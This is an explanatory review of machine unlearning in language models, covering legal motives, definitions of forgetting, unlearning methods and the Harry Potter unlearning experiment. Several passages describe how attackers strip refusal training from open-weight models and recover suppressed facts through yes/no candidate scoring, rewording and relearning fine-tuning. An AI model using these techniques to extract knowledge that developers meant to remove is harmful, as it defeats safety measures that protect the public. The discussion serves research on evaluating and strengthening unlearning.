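# Behavioral and Knowledge-Level Targets for Unlearning in Language Models

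## The problem of forgetting in language models

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model forget something, such as a person's details, the text of a novel, or a dangerous skill. This is especially hard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn from enormous collections of text and keep no record of what they learned from each passage. The term "unlearning" commonly covers any change to a trained model that is meant to make it forget, but some researchers object to this broad use. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for deleting the influence of precisely specified training data, and would call everything else suppression, editing or alignment.

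The earliest demand for unlearning came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people require companies to erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning researchers came to read the article as covering trained models as well as stored records, though this reading is still debated. Later demands came from copyright owners. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. It also mentions a €15 million privacy fine that Italy imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which OpenAI later had set aside in court.

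Safety teams want models that cannot help someone build a weapon, and they worry most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually train a model to decline dangerous requests, but an attacker with the weights can easily remove that training, and the model still has the dangerous knowledge. If the knowledge itself were gone, an attacker who removed the refusals would recover little. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested this idea at the AI company Reflection, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material.

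The groups that want language models to forget have different goals. A privacy claimant may object to a company's use of their data even if no chatbot ever repeats it. A publisher suing over copied passages cares a great deal about what the model outputs. A safety team has to consider what a determined stranger could extract from the model.

### How a language model holds a fact

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Canada is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Ottawa", a little on "Toronto" and almost none on "banana". To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

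The calculation is a long chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers, and the weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that go into it. Pretraining sets them. The developer starts from random values, runs the model over a vast body of text, and keeps nudging the weights in whatever direction makes the actual next tokens more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss,

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

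where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

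Training a language model does not store the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada as a separate record. A database administrator could find and delete such a record, but Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly pick out and delete one piece of information from a model's weights.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how two models with eight billion weights complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They ran the same sentence about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", and swapped the internal signals from that run into the Merkel run at one layer after another. If the model still answered "German", the swapped layers weren't necessary for the answer. Most facts required several layers, often with unneeded layers in between. For most facts, a second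 set of layers, longer and deeper than the usual one, could also produce the answer. An edit that disables the usual set may therefore leave the model able to retrieve the fact through the second.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons (small units inside a layer) tied to particular people and places. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they found a neuron for Barack Obama. Reversing its signal cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. The method worked for 131 of the 200 popular names they tried, though the effects were weaker in the six other models. The result is impressive, but the method can't remove a single fact. The model uses the neuron to access everything it holds about Obama, so silencing it blocks recall of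 his birthplace as well as his spouse. The intervention also leaves the weights unchanged, so recall returns when it stops.

### The retrained model and why it is usually missing

The classical aim of unlearning does not depend on where a model stores what it learned. The target is a retrained reference, a new model trained from scratch on the original training data without the documents to be forgotten (the forget set). Nothing in this model's weights can come from the forget set. An unlearning method succeeds if it makes the original model nearly indistinguishable from the retrained reference, preferably with a tiny fraction of the computation that retraining requires. As Yoon and colleagues point out, this defines both what the method has to remove and what to compare the result with.

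For a large language model, the comparison is rarely possible, most obviously because retraining is so expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that the cost of such runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. No company will repeat a run like that for one person's deletion request, and the requests keep coming. A developer can make deletion cheaper by training separate sub-models on separate slices of the data, so that only one of them has to be retrained. But the developer has to set this up before training starts, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it impractical for models already trained and deployed.

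Even with an unlimited budget, it would be hard to identify every document to remove to make a language model forget that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The fact appears in encyclopedia entries, but also in news reports, quizzes, school essays and hotel reviews that mention the view of Parliament, and nobody has a list of all these documents. Xu and colleagues point out more generally that a fact or capability may come from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set can omit some of the documents the model learned it from. The problem is even harder for outsiders checking a company's work, since they usually can't see the training data.

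Many unlearning requests don't mention data. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting bomb-making would mean forgetting only the step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to the author's life, the novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions. Someone has to decide what each request covers, because the training data doesn't determine it.

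*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually represent the person, book or ability a model should forget (the forget target). They write or collect a set of passages or questions about it, called the forget set, and a second collection, the retain set, that covers what the model should still know. This makes the problem workable, but a model can learn to fail on the forget set and still hold the knowledge that the set is meant to represent. This limitation matters for almost every result in the field.

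Retraining can also fail to satisfy the person who requested it. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains the model. The new model may still generate that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

### Three targets in place of the missing model

Without a retrained model to compare against, researchers have to define successful unlearning another way. Most definitions use one of three targets.

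One target for unlearning is to act like an ignorant model, real or imagined, that never learned the forget target. This keeps the spirit of the classical aim but doesn't require a list of documents. An ignorant model asked for the capital of Canada probably won't refuse to answer, because nothing marks the question as special. It will guess, perhaps Toronto, and may even guess Ottawa now and then if it has learned that Ottawa is a large Canadian city. A model that never says "Ottawa" therefore suppresses the answer more than this target requires.

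Another target is for the model to be unable to produce the knowledge. It may say anything except "Ottawa." This is easier to test because it needs no theory of what ignorance would look like, but the result depends heavily on how many ways the tester asks.

The most demanding target is resistance to recovery. The knowledge should stay lost under elicitation, which means attempts to draw it out with carefully chosen inputs, and under a relearning test, in which the tester fine-tunes the model a little to see whether the knowledge returns. Absolute resistance is impossible because, as Proud and Fram note, an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch. The realistic goal is to make recovery require a lot of computing power. In a relearning test, the return of a fact used in the fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model had kept it, since a single sentence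 can teach the capital of Canada to a model that never knew it. The evidence is much stronger when other forgotten facts, which the fine-tuning never mentioned, come back too.

### Refusal, suppression and removal

Suppose someone asks an unlearned model for the capital of Canada and doesn't get "Ottawa". There are at least three explanations. The model may have learned to decline the question, whether or not its weights contain the answer (refusal). The weights may still contain the fact, but the model seldom expresses it and might instead say "Toronto" or produce gibberish (suppression). Or the weights may no longer contain the fact (removal). The fact often remains in the weights of a model that refuses, so a single model can show both refusal and suppression.

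Proud and Fram found that models trained to refuse questions can still retain the answers. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker stripped the refusals away. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest candidate answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa for the capital of Canada, and asked the refusing models whether each one was correct, yes or no. They took the candidate with the strongest lean towards "yes". When the right answer was on the list, this method found it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model.

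The method scored 83.7% across all 159 questions, including those where the right answer was not among the candidates, while the small model's own majority guess scored 85.2%. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by querying the refusing models. The result is still reasonably good evidence that those models retain the facts, because a model that had really lost them would have had no good way to choose among the candidates.

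The line between suppression and removal is probably not sharp. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a middle stage in which the knowledge is weakened inside the model and may partly return. It also treats full removal in large models as an open problem. No test observes removal directly. Researchers can only try to get the model to produce "Ottawa", and how strongly a failure suggests removal depends on how thorough the attempts were.

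### The main families of method

Gradient ascent, the crudest approach, changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, which makes that text less probable. Lizzo and Heck describe it as notoriously unstable and say it often ruins unrelated abilities, which is one form of over-forgetting. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set at the same time, to preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

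Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget set less probable, but it measures the drop against a frozen copy of the original model. It scales down the gradient as the probabilities fall further below the copy's, which slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that text about the forget target pushes the internal signals in chosen layers towards a fixed random direction, and later layers receive something close to noise. On other text, training keeps the signals near their original values.

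Researchers disagree about what these methods achieve. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as controlling behavior while leaving internal traces. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because both act on the probability of particular outputs. Proud and Fram's results for RMU also look a lot like suppression. After their eight deepest edits, the models were much worse at ranking the correct completion of a geography statement above wrong ones, but they still picked out the true answer every time when asked yes-or-no questions. The edits also damaged other abilities more than the limits Proud and Fram had set allowed.

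Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer questions about the forget target with "I don't know" or "I cannot provide information on that". The method is simple and gives tidy outputs, but the model can also start refusing unrelated questions.

Training on substitute answers teaches the model a falsehood in place of a fact, such as that the capital of Canada is Toronto. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, found this surprisingly destructive. In one eight-billion-parameter model, the plain version of this method reduced accuracy on unrelated questions by 1.3 points for every point of forgetting, compared with 0.28 for gradient ascent. They attributed part of the damage to carelessly invented training examples, such as ones that gave Stephen King several different birthplaces.

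A filter is a separate program that checks the user's question or the model's answer and blocks anything about the forget target, leaving the model itself unchanged. The filter has to recognize the target to block it, so the system as a whole still holds the information the filter is meant to hide, as Bogen and colleagues observe of a filter for Spiderman. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

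## Definitions of forgetting and the arguments over them

Several groups of researchers have turned the targets for unlearning into mathematics. Their definitions disagree, sometimes about very simple cases.

### Removal as zero information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a question with two plausible answers, whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948, but in a hypothetical second world it is 1949, and every textbook and news archive gives that date. A developer in each world trains a model on that world's text, then applies the same unlearning method to the founding date. If the method really removes the date, someone who receives one of the two sets of weights should be unable to tell which world it came from. Any differences between the weights must come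 from chance in training and not depend on the date.

Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after the original training and $U$ for the unlearning method. The method removes the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers, the initial uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the weights removes none of that uncertainty if the mutual information is zero, and all of it if the mutual information is one bit.

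This definition doesn't refer to the model's answers, so a model can get every question wrong and still retain the facts. Suppose the right year is 1948 in our world and 1949 in the imaginary one, and a method suppresses the right year so strongly that the model always picks the other. The model scores 0% on such questions, but anyone who knows the method can flip its answers and be right every time, so the weights still carry the full bit. A model that had lost these facts would get about half of them right.

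A successful attack puts a floor under the amount of information left. If an attacker with no other source for the answer gets it right with probability $p$, then

$$I(U(\theta), Y) \ge 1 - H_2(p), \qquad H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty left when a guess between two equally likely answers is right with probability $p$. At 75% accuracy it is about 0.81 bits, so at least 0.19 bits remain in the weights. At 90% it is 0.47 bits, so at least 0.53 remain. With four equally likely answers, 75% accuracy would imply that at least 0.79 of a possible two bits remain. A single correct guess could be luck, so testers average over many facts, and the two-answer figures then apply to the average fact.

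In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) use the same inequality in the other direction. They measure, in terms of information, how much the forget set still shifts a model's predictions, and show that capping this information also caps how accurately anyone can detect the shift.

A failed attack gives no comparable evidence of removal. At 50% accuracy, the formula gives a lower bound of zero bits, which is trivially true. To prove removal, a tester would have to show that no better attack exists, and nobody can do that for a model with billions of weights. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation in their own attack, a relearning test that checks only facts left out of the fine-tuning. They expect it could miss facts that an unlearning method had hidden in separate parts of the model, but they still think accuracy near chance makes low mutual information probable. That seems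 fair for an attack with a good record of exposing hidden facts, but it is a judgment about the attack and sets no upper limit on the information that remains.

The definition also works only for answers that nobody could practically guess. A model with general knowledge of history can rule out implausible ages for the WHO, and one with general knowledge of Canada can narrow down the possible capitals. Birthdays and phone numbers suit the definition, but a skill like coding doesn't break up into independent, unguessable facts. Some researchers instead define forgetting by whether a fact still follows from what the model retains, or by how many guesses an attacker needs.

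Deeb and Roger also concede that zero information is stricter than safety requires. Suppose a model's weights held the founding date in a cipher that would take longer than the age of the universe to break. The weights would still determine the answer in principle, so the mutual information would be a full bit, but a safety team would be very happy with the model because nobody could recover the date in practice.

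Other definitions use quantities that are easier to measure. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) define residual knowledge as the information about the target that the original and unlearned models' internal signals share as the models process text. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) defines its forget target as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens at the point in an answer where the fact would first appear, such as the year in a sentence about the WHO's founding. It compares the model's uncertainty at that point with its uncertainty about invented facts that the model can't have seen. Both definitions are weaker than Deeb and Roger's, because a fact could remain in the weights without affecting the signals or probabilities on the text a tester uses.

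### Non-disclosure and the ladder of forgetting

A different kind of definition ignores the weights and looks only at what comes out. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, begin with a list of facts to forget. For each fact $k$, let $\mathcal{Y}(k)$ be all the responses that would reveal it, in any wording. The unlearned model must satisfy

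$$\Pr[\,y \in \mathcal{Y}(k) \mid x\,] \le \varepsilon$$

for every query $x$ and every fact $k$ on the list, where $y$ is the model's response and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Its general abilities should stay about the same.

A definition that requires non-disclosure on every query is hard to test, because no tester can try them all. Kim and colleagues give an example from TOFU, a benchmark made of invented authors, including Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. After unlearning with RMU, a model produced gibberish when asked directly about the father's profession, but it answered "civil engineer" when asked about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. Passing a test is therefore evidence of non-disclosure only for questions similar to those in the test.

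No useful model could meet the definition if it were taken literally. A user can type "The WHO dates from 1948" and ask the model to repeat it, and any model that follows instructions will disclose the fact. Kim and colleagues handle this by training their system to distinguish forgotten content from material already in the user's question.

Their method shows that a system can reduce disclosure without removing knowledge from the model. The original model drafts an answer, the system looks up the most relevant entries in a stored list of forbidden facts, and a small add-on rewrites the draft if it reveals one of them. The original model's weights don't change, and the system keeps a written record of everything it is supposed to have forgotten. On indirect questions about the invented authors, the method cut leakage by 69.2%, against 6.7% for RMU. That is a large improvement, but still far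 from a small $\varepsilon$ on every query.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* arranges the possible targets on a ladder, according to the attacker each could withstand:

- Behavioral suppression, the bottom rung, holds against someone who can only send ordinary prompts.
- Representation-level attenuation, the partial weakening mentioned earlier, raises the cost for an attacker who also knows the model's design and can try a little relearning.
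- True forgetting means behaving like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The survey credits it with withstanding even an attacker who holds the weights.

According to the survey, the lowest level of forgetting is enough to stop a model reciting copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge requires the highest. *SoK* similarly says that suppression may be sufficient for many commercial uses if the model doesn't reproduce the target under the expected conditions.

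Matching the defense to the attacker is sensible, but even the strongest defense, true forgetting in the survey's sense, can fail against an attacker who has the weights. A model retrained without the forget set can still learn the fact from another document, and the attacker may well find it. True forgetting protects against this attacker only if the forget set covers every source of the fact, which is a lot to assume for hazardous knowledge.

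### Where the targets come apart

Three made-up models show the disagreement. A tester asks each one whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949.

Suppose one model learned a date in the WHO's history during pretraining, its developer then trained it to refuse all questions about the WHO, and it always refuses. A second model never read the date and picks a year at random when asked. A third model's developer received a request to delete a newspaper article that mentions the date and retrained the model from scratch without the article, but the model still learned the date from an encyclopedia.

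| Model | Behaves like a model retrained without the forget set? | Keeps the date from users? | No information about the date in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, but knows | No | Yes | No |
| Never learned it, and guesses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost the article, kept the encyclopedia | Yes | No | No |

The refusing model fails the retraining comparison because a model that didn't know the date would guess instead. The guessing model answers "1948" half the time, so it breaks any non-disclosure rule with $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. A tester who counts right answers as leaks would therefore penalize the guessing model, even though it is the only one of the three that doesn't know the date. The last model fully satisfies its deletion request but still gives the date to anyone who asks.

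In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) quantify this last kind of conflict. If the retrained model gives the forbidden answer a probability of $\rho$, and a non-disclosure rule caps it at a lower value $\alpha$, then any model that satisfies the rule must differ from the retrained model by at least $\rho - \alpha$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers. For example, if the encyclopedia leads the retrained model to say "1948" with probability 0.7, and the rule allows at most 0.01, the two models differ by at least 0.69.

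The proof is almost immediate, since the forbidden answer alone accounts for a gap of that size. The result is still a problem for many unlearning methods. According to Cong and colleagues, training a model to refuse reproduces the retrained model only if the retrained model would also refuse. Training it to spread its probability evenly over the answers works only if the retrained model gives them equal probability. Lowering an answer's probability is right only if the remaining data give that answer almost no support. If a developer blocks only the exact wording, the model will still leak paraphrases, but blocking more widely starts to remove answers that the model should have kept.

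Cong and colleagues' method estimates how much the forget set raised the score of each candidate token, and subtracts that amount as the model generates its answer. If the estimates are good, the system behaves like the retrained model. But the original weights are unchanged, so a system can match a retrained model's outputs without having similar weights. Anyone who obtains the original weights can skip the subtraction.

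The right target depends on the purpose of unlearning. Xu, Ni and colleagues describe a model trained on a *Washington Post* article and a *New York Times* article about the same event, when the developer had permission to use only the *Post*. Removing the "marginal" information would take out the *Times*'s phrasing and anything that only the *Times* reported. Removing the "full" information would also take out the event itself. They call marginal removal the natural objective, and that seems right for copyright, which protects a writer's expression and not the facts. But it could be useless for a safety team. If instructions for making a toxin appear in both a deleted paper and a licensed textbook, marginal unlearning leaves the instructions in the model.

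### Deleting data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars, group these difficulties into five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do.

Suppressing a model's outputs doesn't remove training data, so it probably won't satisfy a law that explicitly demands removal, and removing training data doesn't reliably suppress outputs. CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, illustrates the second point. All of its training images carry Creative Commons licenses, and they include no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse pictures. But they do include people's own licensed photographs, some from places like Disney World, and Mickey appears in some of those. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws something that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's character. If Disney had asked for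 the removal of every unlicensed picture, CommonCanvas would already be equivalent to a model retrained without them, and it would still generate that image.

The model could draw Mickey because the photographs supplied the likeness, so this is the encyclopedia problem again, with pictures. The developer could delete the photographs too, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that there is a good place to stop. Preventing every drawing that looks too much like Mickey might mean making the model forget other cartoon mice. Removing comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human form would probably prevent drawings of Spiderman, but it would also ruin the model.

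A third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on the user's prompt. Suppose a company retrains its model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user types in the person's address and demographic details and asks about their health. The model may combine these details with patterns from the other people's records and reveal something sensitive and true, even with no trace of the person's own records in its weights.

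Another mismatch is between a model's outputs and how people use them. A harmless answer can help with a harmful project, and no change to the model can control what people do with an answer once they have it. This is true of nearly every safety measure, so it seems the weakest of the five mismatches as a criticism of unlearning in particular. The last mismatch is collateral damage, where removing one set of facts may change the answers to seemingly unrelated questions in ways that are hard to predict.

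Bogen and colleagues also explain why a retrained model is poor evidence in court. A company accused of copying might retrain without the plaintiff's work and show that the new model still produces similar output, to argue that the work wasn't the cause. But other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. A change in output after retraining doesn't prove that the work was the cause either, because training involves chance, and two models trained on the same data can produce quite different outputs.

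### The argument over the word "unlearning"

The position paper by Yoon and colleagues deals with the randomness of training by comparing whole distributions of models. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set. In exact unlearning, the method produces each possible set of weights with the same probability as training from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Approximate unlearning allows a tolerance $\tau$:

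$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution of possible results and $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Yoon and colleagues accept many choices of $\mathrm{Dist}$, including ones that compare only the models' behavior. They insist on the baseline, which must always be retraining without $F$.

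Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for this because most other goals, like forgetting Stephen King, depend on a policy that someone has to invent. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, for example, someone must also decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. They also think the shared name leads to bad tests. Researchers present a method as data deletion, then report success because the model fails questions about the forget set. A model that refuses everything scores very well on such a test, while a faithfully retrained model can score worse because it still gives partly correct answers. This is a good criticism, as the refusing and guessing models above show. They add that a skill learned from the forget set can survive even when the model won't answer any questions from it.

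To their credit, Yoon and colleagues set out five opposing views and answer each one.

The simplest argument for a broad definition of unlearning is that the word means "making a model forget something," whether the target is a dataset or a dangerous topic. Critics of this definition agree that policy goals are worth pursuing, but say that when different goals share a name, readers can't tell which guarantee a paper offers. Even researchers who use a map of related facts to set the scope of forgetting have to choose where the map ends.

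A more practical critic might say that it is enough for the model not to answer, because the harm happens when a user sees the content. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the only aim is to control outputs, but not when someone has to remove the data's influence or when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning.

Another objection to defining success by comparison with a retrained model is that retraining may be too expensive for anyone to do. Defenders of the definition reply that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach. They say researchers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before the forget set entered training, and state what it fails to capture, or they can call their goal something else.

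Another critic might doubt that anyone wants the retrained model, since it may make up an answer to a question the original model could answer, or still give the "forgotten" answer because it learned it elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues grant both points but say that neither counts against the definition, which doesn't require truthfulness or silence. The reply is consistent but concedes a lot, because successfully deleting a document doesn't help someone who wants a fact removed if the fact is also in the remaining data.

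The final proposal is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a suitable test, and "machine unlearning" and "data unlearning" still refer to retraining. This concession resolves most of the dispute about the word, but not the claim that deleting a dataset is an objective target while policy targets are not.

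One good reply from defenders of policy targets is that choosing the forget set is usually a policy decision too. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) traced songs and books through large collections of text. They found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file on GitHub and in a sandwich review. In one training corpus, matching runs of five words covered 94.2% of the song, and the matches came from at least 147 documents. "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, partly matches a corpus older than the song because it quotes a poem from 1910. Someone has to decide whether that poem belongs in the forget set.

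Unlearning can suppress too much even when the algorithm has the right text. When Jha and colleagues skipped the search and gave the algorithm the exact passages used in the test, the models almost stopped reproducing the works they were meant to suppress, but they also became much worse at reproducing other works.

Yoon and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that a forget set can be hard to specify, but say their core objection is to targets that a policy defines. A policy target can be just as definite, however, once it is written down. Non-disclosure leaves little to interpretation if it comes with a list of facts, a rule for what counts as revealing them and a value of $\varepsilon$. It is hard to verify, but so is equivalence to a model that is too expensive to train. Deeb and Roger's definition is better still, because the baseline for an unguessable fact is chance and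 no retrained model is needed. This definition covers only a narrow class of facts, but for that class the target is as objective as anything in the position paper.

The defender can also question $\mathrm{Dist}$. If it may compare behavior alone, a lenient choice of prompts or tolerance can make a method look good. Cong and colleagues' system, which leaves every original weight in place, could then count as approximate unlearning if its outputs came close enough to the retrained model's. Yet Yoon and colleagues class methods that adjust a model's scores during generation as external filters because the weights don't change. It is hard to see how they can keep that classification and also allow a purely behavioral $\mathrm{Dist}$.

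## What a model should say about forgotten content

Suppose a developer makes a model forget the Harry Potter novels, and a user asks where Harry went to school. A wrong answer can mislead the user, and a conspicuous refusal can reveal what the developer wanted the model to forget. Researchers have tried at least six kinds of response.

| Response | What it reveals | Whom it can mislead | Target it serves |
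|---|---|---|---|
| Generic continuation: "the local primary school" | Little, if an ignorant model would say something similar | A user who takes a guess for a fact | Acting like an ignorant model |
| "I don't know" | Little, if the model says this about everything it doesn't know | Anyone who takes it as proof of removal | Non-disclosure, and acting like an ignorant model that admits ignorance |
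| Open refusal: "I can't discuss that" | That someone restricted the subject | Almost nobody | Non-disclosure |
| Substitute falsehood: "Eton College" | Little in any single answer | Every user who believes it | Non-disclosure |
| Flat distribution: the same probability for every school on a list | An oddly even choice, to anyone who can see the probabilities | A user who sees only the school that chance picked | Non-disclosure, except for lucky picks |
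| Incoherent text: "197" | That the model behaves strangely on this subject | A user who mistakes the fragment for an answer | Non-disclosure |

None of these responses provides resistance to recovery, because a model can give any of them with the books still in its weights.

### The Harry Potter experiment

The generic continuation comes from *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which Eldan and Russinovich (2023) at Microsoft tried to make Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget J. K. Rowling's novels. They wanted it to behave like a model retrained without the books.

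Gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books wouldn't make a model respond as if it had never read them. If a passage reads "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict what follows "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gave nearly all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" for long enough would just produce "Hermione". Training needs a different prediction to aim for. For every token in the books, Eldan and Russinovich therefore asked what a model that had never read the books would have predicted, which they called the generic prediction.

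They had no such model to consult, so they estimated its predictions by combining two methods. One of them relies on the fact that training a model further on a text is easy, even if untraining it is not. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the novels and on about a million tokens of synthetic discussion of them. This reinforced model was so steeped in the books that it completed "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, although nothing in the prompt mentioned the series. If a token's score rises between the original model and the reinforced one, the token probably owes something to the books. The formula subtracts that rise several times over:

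$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}).$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores, one per token, which the model converts into probabilities. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. Here is the calculation for three possible continuations of "Harry Potter studies", with invented scores:

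| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Rise after ReLU | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 8.0 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 8.0 − 5 × 0.6 = 5.0 |
| art | 6.5 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.5 |
| law | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 − 5 × 0.1 = 5.5 |

"Magic" drops from first place to last, and "art" becomes the generic prediction. Without the ReLU, "art" would have risen to 7.0 only because the reinforced model gave it a slightly lower score.

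The formula can also pick the wrong word. Suppose the baseline scores are 9.0 for "Ron" and 8.8 for "Hermione", and the reinforced model, which predicts the scene better, gives them 8.9 and 9.1. The formula leaves "Ron" at 9.0 and cuts "Hermione" to 7.3, so training would push the model towards "Ron". The formula also changes little where the baseline model already gives a word almost all the probability, since further training barely raises that word's score.

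The other method replaces the names. Eldan and Russinovich gave passages to GPT-4 and asked it to list expressions specific to the books, with a generic equivalent for each. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 "anchor terms", in which Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". They used the dictionary to replace the terms in the novels, then recorded what the original model predicted at each point. The model should be much less likely to predict magic when the text is about an unknown boy called Jon.

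The aim was to break the link between Harry and Hogwarts. Renaming Harry inside the model would have achieved nothing, because a user could swap the names back, so the model had to see the original names and learn generic continuations. But from a sentence such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model would learn to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. To prevent this, the researchers left repeat appearances of a term out of the training loss and lowered the probability of its replacement.

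To combine the methods, they took the baseline scores from the translated text and the reinforced scores from the original text. The token with the highest generic score at each position became the label. They then fine-tuned the original model on the original novels with these labels for roughly 150 steps. In one passage, the model learned to predict "gaze" after "They directed their", where Rowling wrote "wands".

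The fine-tuning took about half an hour on four GPUs. The model's familiarity score, measured on 300 prompts about the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. GPT-4 sorted the completions into categories, and a name or detail unique to the books counted five times as much as an unprompted mention of a wizard, so the score isn't the share of prompts that leaked. GPT-4 made mistakes, so the researchers checked the final completions by hand. Results on general benchmarks fell only slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Neither the reinforced model nor the dictionary worked as well alone. The reinforced model failed on basic prompts about Harry's best friends, and the dictionary could match the low familiarity score only by lowering the benchmark results further.

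After unlearning, the model gave Harry's best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". Someone who hasn't read the books could reasonably continue a story that way. But the model also answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by describing a British actor, writer and director, which is false but sounds factual. A generic prediction suits a model that continues text much better than it suits an assistant that people consult for information.

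Eldan and Russinovich admitted to some leaks. The model still gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents, and it still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist. They described the leaks as things one could learn from Wikipedia, and guessed that the leaks came from material outside the forget set. They released the model and invited others to attack it, and later researchers elicited more leaks by rewording questions.

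The method probably worked partly because Rowling's vocabulary is so distinctive. Eldan and Russinovich point out that non-fiction has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas. Renaming the elements in a chemistry textbook, for example, would not make its content generic.

### Falsehoods and flat answers

Later methods in this family train the model on substitute facts, often about real people. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, object that such methods add knowledge and remove none. They call this obfuscation, and they define real unlearning by the model's uncertainty:

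$$H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\, D) \approx H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\, D \setminus F).$$

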